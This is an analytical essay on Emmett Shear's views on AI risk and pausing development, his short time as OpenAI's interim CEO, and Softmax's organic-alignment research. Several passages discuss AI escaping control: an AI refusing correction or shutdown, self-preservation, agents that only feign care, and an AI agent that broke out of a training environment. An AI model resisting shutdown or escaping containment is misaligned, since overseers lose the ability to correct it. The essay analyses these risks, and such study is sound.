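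OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review and this testimony can both be right. A director could object to being misled about whether anyone had checked GPT-4 Turbo without particularly fearing the model itself. That complaint is about honesty, but it matters more because the directors' job was to oversee a technology they thought could become dangerous. The checks were crude by Toner's own account, as she said that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

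None of this shows that the board wanted Shear's "1-2". Reviewing a model before release might delay it by a few weeks, while his proposal would have slowed the whole field for years. A company can follow every safety procedure and still train larger models as fast as it can buy the computers. The closest thing to a complaint about speed came from Murati, who told Altman in 2022 that "constant panic" over projects and goals was causing chaos. She wanted clearer priorities and fewer sudden changes, and gave no sign of wanting AI to progress more slowly.

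### How the board arrived at Shear

The order in which the directors chose interim CEOs is some of the best evidence of what they wanted. They first chose Murati, who as chief technology officer had helped run OpenAI at its existing pace. In a 2022 message quoted by Heath, she had argued for bringing its technology "to as many people as possible" and keeping its lead, though she disliked rushing out a model just because a competitor was about to release one. The directors may not have seen the message, but they knew her job. If they had fired Altman to slow the company down, she was an odd choice to replace him.

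The board replaced Murati because she was undoing its decision to fire Altman. 凤凰网科技 reported that the board put Shear in her place when she moved quickly to bring Altman back. Toner testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" after the firing. The directors needed someone who would accept Altman's removal and could start that night, which ruled out most of OpenAI's senior staff.

The board reportedly also approached Nat Friedman and Alex Wang, who turned the job down. Friedman had run GitHub when it launched Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and Wang's company sold training data to AI developers. Neither was known for wanting AI to slow down. If the reports are accurate, support for a slowdown is very unlikely to have been a condition of the job, and Shear may have got it mainly because he was willing to take it.

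However, his fears probably did not put the directors off. Heath reports that before the firing they had considered adding four AI safety experts to the board: Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, whom Bartlett had cited to Shear. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people with "more of a commercial startup background" and contributed to the deadlock. Shear's p(doom) would not have shocked directors who had considered appointing Christiano. They may even have counted it in Shear's favour, along with his years of running a large technology company.

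It is uncertain whether the directors knew of Shear's remarks. Axios mentioned his support for a slowdown in its report on the appointment, so the information was easy to find. But the testimony above is about why they removed Altman and doesn't cover what they had read about his successor. Shear wrote that he "got a call" but didn't name the caller. He told Mercury that he had been consulting for Anthropic before he joined OpenAI. A director might have heard of his work on AI that way, but no evidence connects that work with the offer.

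Murati sent her "rando twitch guy" text on the night of the appointment, when she told Altman that the directors wanted "a new ceo in place tonight". The phrase suggests that she thought the choice was arbitrary, but she was losing the job to Shear and hoped that Nadella could "help undo this". She was also reporting a decision she had no part in. Her text is equally consistent with the directors panicking and looking for anyone willing, and with them deliberately choosing a doomer whose views she didn't know.

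She wrote more about the directors' motive in another text to Altman, saying that they "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want his "hand on agi". This is a second-hand account from someone who opposed the directors and was writing to the man they had fired. If she was right, they objected to Altman controlling AGI, but her text doesn't show how soon they wanted it built.

### What Shear planned, and his threat to resign

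Shear's statement is the closest thing to a record of what he and the board had agreed. In his first 30 days, he planned to hire an independent investigator to report on the events leading up to his appointment, keep consulting staff and outsiders, and rebuild the management team to "drive results for our customers". He said he might also push for "significant governance changes". He did not plan to pause training, delay a model or add safety rules, and he wrote that he wanted to protect OpenAI and "grow it further".

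Shear's remark that the board supported selling OpenAI's models is the most specific evidence that the directors didn't hire him to slow the business down, but he had a strong reason to say this to staff who were threatening to leave. The remark doesn't cover research, though nobody has produced evidence of a private agreement to train new models more slowly.

Shear soon seemed to know less about the firing than his statement had implied. Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the board had not told even him why it fired Altman, and that he did not plan to stay unless it explained its reasoning in writing. According to later accounts, he threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence against Altman.

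This is hard to reconcile with his claim that he checked the reasoning before he accepted. Perhaps the directors had given him a short explanation by phone and he now wanted it in writing, with details he could show to staff. The directors didn't tell others much either. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that executives at one meeting gave them 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said the executive team would quit if they did neither. Lopatto and Field (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that Altman testified the board told him only that he had not been consistently candid.

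If Shear made the reported threat, his denial that safety was the cause is weaker evidence, because it rests on little more than the directors' word. But the threat also counts against the theory that they recruited him to slow OpenAI down, since they would have had to tell him about the plan and he would have had less need to demand their reasons. The report came from unnamed people, some of whom may have wanted Altman back and benefited from showing that the board was losing its own appointee.

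Shear then helped negotiate Altman's return. Gizmodo quoted him calling it "the pathway that maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved". Most of the staff were ready to follow Altman to Microsoft, so keeping him out would probably have moved the same research to a company where OpenAI's nonprofit board had no say over it. Someone who wanted AI to slow down could support his return for that reason alone.

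## What Shear has said about slowing AI since

Late on 21 November 2023, Shear welcomed Altman's return in a post on X, which Taylor (2023) reproduced in full in *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman’s replacement*. Shear wrote, "Coming into OpenAI, I wasn't sure what the right path would be". He gave no reasons for thinking that Altman's return served safety best and didn't mention how fast OpenAI or anyone else should develop AI.

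He explained the decision the following June in Greenberg's *Worldviews, altruism, and embracing variance (with Emmett Shear)* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast episode. He had reasoned that, whether or not the board had made a terrible mistake, someone who didn't really want to be chief executive could help. If the truth was something stranger, he could quit. He spent about a day questioning people, decided that "unwinding what had just happened" was in OpenAI's best interest, and spent about a day and a half doing it. He declined to condemn the directors, saying that they had obviously erred in hindsight but might have made "the correct mistake" given what they knew.

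### The Mercury interview, December 2023

Shear first returned to AI risk at length in his two-part interview with Mercury. In the first part, Segan's *Emmett Shear on AI’s culture wars*, he sorted the factions by what they expect AI to become. Some people doubt that current methods lead to general intelligence, so they treat AI as an ordinary technology and argue only about how much to regulate it. Others expect human-level AI but doubt that it could improve itself much further. They expect large changes but little danger, since humans "aren't that dangerous".

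A third camp expects AI to reach human level and then keep improving itself with no obvious endpoint. Shear put both the original e/acc believers and the people most afraid of AI in this camp. In his view, they disagree only about whether it would be bad for machines to replace humanity. He counted himself among those who are afraid and saw "a substantial chance, if we do it wrong, that it kills us all".

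He disagreed with Yudkowsky about how close human-level AI was. Shear thought that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would lead there "eventually", but that people overrate anything that talks, as they had with ELIZA, an early chatbot with little or no intelligence. He said ChatGPT could reason about simple new situations but mostly matched patterns it had seen before. It had learned passively from examples, whereas he believed that real learning requires a system to act and respond to the results.

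In August he had called himself a doomer. He now told Segan that he kept both e/acc and the pause symbol out of his X profile because such labels poison a person's thinking.

### A pause near human level

Shear told Mercury that he was "not that into slowing down right now" because he thought AI wasn't close enough to human level. He said the pause should come "right around when you're getting close".

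He defended this timing from an engineer's point of view. Yudkowsky, he said, is a philosopher and mathematician who looks for the correct answer before anyone builds anything. Engineers build something small that works, then something bigger, and learn general principles along the way. A team building its longest bridge yet would rather not use a technique it has never tried. Shear agreed with Yudkowsky that AI would start to behave unpredictably as it became superintelligent, or far more capable than people. The most useful systems to study would therefore be those just short of human level, because they would most closely resemble the dangerous ones while people could still experiment on them. By this reasoning, a pause in 2023 would have given researchers more time with systems too weak to reveal much about the danger.

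He also hoped that AI itself would help. He argued that a human-level system with any sense of self-preservation should oppose building a superintelligence that might wipe it out too. But such a system might care little about its own survival, or might see a successor as a way to carry on its goals. Researchers who had not yet solved alignment would also have trouble knowing whether its advice was honest.

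Shear did not want to abandon the technology, and doubted that anyone could. If people keep their laptops, he said, somebody will eventually discover self-improving AI on one. He was glad that the work still took "giant research agencies", where colleagues could check it. His reasoning is also an argument against a very long slowdown, because with cheaper computing, people working unsupervised could make the discovery.

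The plan's main weakness is that developers have to recognise the threshold before they cross it. AI abilities don't all improve together. A system might become good enough at AI research to design its own successor while still failing at tasks that most people find easy, so a developer waiting for human-level performance on every task would stop too late.

The handover of research to AI can also happen gradually, and a developer can always argue that the next small step is still safe. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on an OpenAI blog post that described in unusual detail how far the company had automated its own AI research. OpenAI admitted that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to AI that fully improves itself and stays aligned.

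Rivals would have to stop as well, and Shear's own forecast gives a reason they might not. He told Mercury that whoever first reached human-level AI would be very hard to catch, because they could run "a hundred thousand trained researchers in parallel" on the problem. The leading developer would therefore give up the most by pausing at the point he wanted, and everyone behind would have the strongest reason to keep going and overtake it. An early slowdown also needs cooperation, but each participant would have less to lose by agreeing. In December Shear proposed no way of getting rivals to stop together.

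### The new estimates

Mercury asked Shear how likely the world was to be locked into a path with misaligned AI once AI passed a threshold of advanced self-improvement. He answered "1 to 50%" and said it depended heavily on how people got there. In June he had put the chance of AI catastrophe in general at 5 to 50 percent.

The December question was narrower because it assumed that AI would reach the threshold. If there is an 80 percent chance that AI reaches it, and every such lock-in ends in catastrophe, Shear's 1 to 50 percent becomes 0.8 to 40 percent overall. Other routes to disaster, such as people using weaker AI as a weapon, would have to add about 4 percentage points to the low end and 10 to the high end to match the June range.

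Shear gave no such breakdown. Both ranges could describe the same beliefs if he saw other routes to catastrophe. Otherwise, his lower figure had fallen from 5 percent to 1 percent or less. The top of the range stayed at 50 percent either way, so the interview doesn't show that his worst fears had eased.

He also gave a 90 percent confidence interval of "four to 40 years" for general AI, or December 2027 to December 2063. If he divided the other 10 percent evenly between earlier and later dates, he thought there was a 5 percent chance of general AI before December 2027. He said anyone with a narrower interval should explain how they knew so much about something nobody had built.

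The 40-year range does not fit well with other things Shear said in the interview. He said that language models had proved statistical prediction to be the core of intelligence, that everyone was now looking for the rest, and that "We're going to find it soon." He thought researchers might be only three steps away, even if making existing models larger would not be enough. Someone who believes that has reason to prepare for a pause well before the middle of the range.

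### Whether he had changed his mind

In September, Shear had written that he wanted to slow AI down from a speed of 10 to "1-2". Read literally, the December interview contradicts that post, which was about AI's speed at the time and made no exception for systems far from human level. He had also preferred a slowdown to a pause, but in December he wanted a pause later and no slowdown yet. He mentioned no discovery in those three months that might have made human-level AI seem further away.

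The change could be seen as a refinement, because both proposals were meant to give people time to learn from AI systems before losing control of them. A speed of "1-2" would have spread that time over many years, while a pause near human level would reserve it for the systems most worth studying. "Not that into slowing down right now" is also mild, and leaves room for a slowdown once AI gets closer to that level. His short post on X may have left out conditions that he had space to explain in an interview.

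His view of where the danger lay had barely changed, but he had changed his position on what laboratories should have done in 2023, since they could not both cut their speed by 80 to 90 percent and carry on as before. He didn't attribute the change to his days at OpenAI, and the interview doesn't show when it happened. If he already held the December view when the board appointed him, employees had little reason to fear that he would slow their research at once.

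### Registration and testing, June 2024

Six months later, Shear gave Greenberg a more practical version of the plan, which separated two dangers. The first comes from AI as a powerful new tool. For this danger, he favoured governments' usual approach to technology of waiting for actual harm and then acting against it, because nobody is good at predicting harms. This fits the earlier report that he was generally opposed to regulating technology.

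The second danger was the runaway self-improvement he had described to Bartlett, which he now compared to a critical nuclear reaction with "no clear end point". He did want rules for this danger before any harm occurred. He said that anyone working towards such a system should register, and that somebody should track their progress and test how close each new system came to improving itself. He called this "sort of a sensor network". He thought developers close to the threshold should probably "slow down or stop" unless they had very good reason to believe they understood what would happen beyond it.

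Testing each new system is a better way to recognise the threshold than waiting for AI to seem human, but Shear's proposal is incomplete. He did not name a body to keep the register or explain how it would cover developers in countries that refused to take part. He also said that people do not need to decide in advance what to do when someone gets close, which leaves the hardest decision until the leading developer has the most to lose from it. He thought there was time, since AI was "quite far" from the threshold, though near enough to justify keeping watch.

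In the same interview he distanced himself from effective altruism, which critics had linked to the board that hired him. He joked that it "sounds like a good idea and someone should try it". He liked its insistence that charity should work, but objected to people who were certain that AI risk was the most important problem and devoted their lives to it. "You can't possibly know", he said. He took AI risk seriously but did not rank it above everything else, and he gave wide ranges instead of single estimates.

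### Softmax and organic alignment

Shear had told Mercury that he wanted to do basic research on AI, preferably with methods inspired by biology and unlike those behind language models. In March 2025 he founded Softmax, a company that works on what he calls organic alignment. This means getting AI systems to care about others as members of a group, instead of having people control them from outside.

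Shear starts by rejecting the usual picture, in which developers build a powerful general system, give it a goal that represents everything people value, and add constraints to keep it in line. He told Mercury that developers can't give a capable system an arbitrary goal. Nobody can do that with humans or corporations, the powerful goal-seekers that already exist. Constraints added at the end would also leave a system that was still trying to reshape the world. A more capable system would be better at getting around them, so control would work best on weak AI, where people need it least.

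His model for an alternative is the body. Each cell acts as a small agent with its own goals, as does the liver, and the whole person's goals arise from these without a central process that directs every cell. Similarly, he wants an AI to see the world as full of other agents and to try to align with them. He called this ideal a "machine bodhisattva", after the Buddhist figures who devote themselves to freeing others from suffering.

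Softmax is pursuing this through simulations in which many AI agents interact, according to *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* (Krier and Torenberg, 2025). Fixed rules aren't enough for these agents, which have to work out what the others want, when to cooperate and how their own actions affect the group. Softmax hopes that agents with enough of this experience will come to care about the others, including people. The agents also act and face the consequences, which addresses Shear's complaint that language models learn passively.

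Krier and Torenberg report that Shear sees AI that can say no to harmful requests as the only sustainable path, and thinks it could be catastrophic to treat AGI as a tool instead of a potential being. An AI that obeys every order is only as safe as the person giving the orders. But an AI that can refuse a harmful order can also refuse to let people correct it or shut it down. Developers would need to know that its judgement of harm was good before they could safely let it refuse orders, and establishing that is much of the original alignment problem.

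Other critics ask whether the agents would really care about each other or would only learn that cooperation benefits them. An agent that needs its partners has a reason to treat them well even if it doesn't care about them. If it later became powerful enough to manage without them, it would keep treating them well only if it really cared. Success in a simulation is therefore hard to interpret, because real care and self-interested cooperation look the same while the agents depend on each other.

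Shear has conceded that organic alignment can fail. Replying to a critic on X, he compared failures of control to coups and failures of organic alignment to cancer, in which one part grows at the expense of the whole. In his view, every agent has to keep aligning itself, and the group needs something like an immune system to stop those that go wrong. The critic answered that an immune system protects the body only if defence is not much harder than attack, and that one very capable AI might overwhelm all the others before they could respond.

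The comparison with biology is weaker evidence than it may seem. Evolution had no designer to plan organisms from the top down, so its reliance on cooperating cells doesn't show that planned control works worse. Cells in one body also share nearly all their genes and usually die together, neither of which is true of an AI and a human. Softmax doesn't appear to have published a result that answers these objections. A convincing result would show agents still looking after weaker partners after cooperation stopped benefiting them.

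### The book endorsement and 2026

In September 2025 Shear endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods. He praised them for explaining "why our current path toward ever-more-powerful AIs is extremely dangerous". This is stronger than anything he told Mercury about current systems, but it is about the path AI development is on, and he did not endorse the title's certainty that everyone would die.

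Shear disagreed with the book on some points, according to Shapira (2025) in *Ex-OpenAI CEO Says AI Labs Are Making a HUGE Mistake*. The disagreements may have stemmed from views he gave in earlier interviews, that the chance of a misaligned outcome was 50 percent at most and that engineers could learn to make a safe system by building and testing. Softmax is an attempt to do this. Shapira, who interviewed Shear at the book's launch party, shares his fear of the current path but doubts that Softmax's approach will work.

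Shear has apparently given no new p(doom) figure since December 2023, and no call from him in 2026 for a pause or slowdown has come to light. He was back in the news that spring mainly because of Murati's text about a "rando Twitch guy". Big Technology reported that her texts went viral, became memes on X and inspired songs made with the AI music tool Suno. No reply from Shear about AI risk has surfaced.

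On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, a proposal that partly resembles Shear's pause. Laboratories would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Shear would also let developers continue once they understood what lay ahead, but he would stop them near human level. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Unlike Shear, they offer a common measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. Laboratories could use it to compare models, but it doesn't directly test whether a model can build a better successor, the ability Shear wanted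 to watch for. They would also tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. Both plans depend on rivals stopping too, and neither settles who would check. Altman and Brockman wrote that when an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment in September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". They want shared rules so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind. They also want people to remain in control of AI, which Shear no longer thinks is the right aim.
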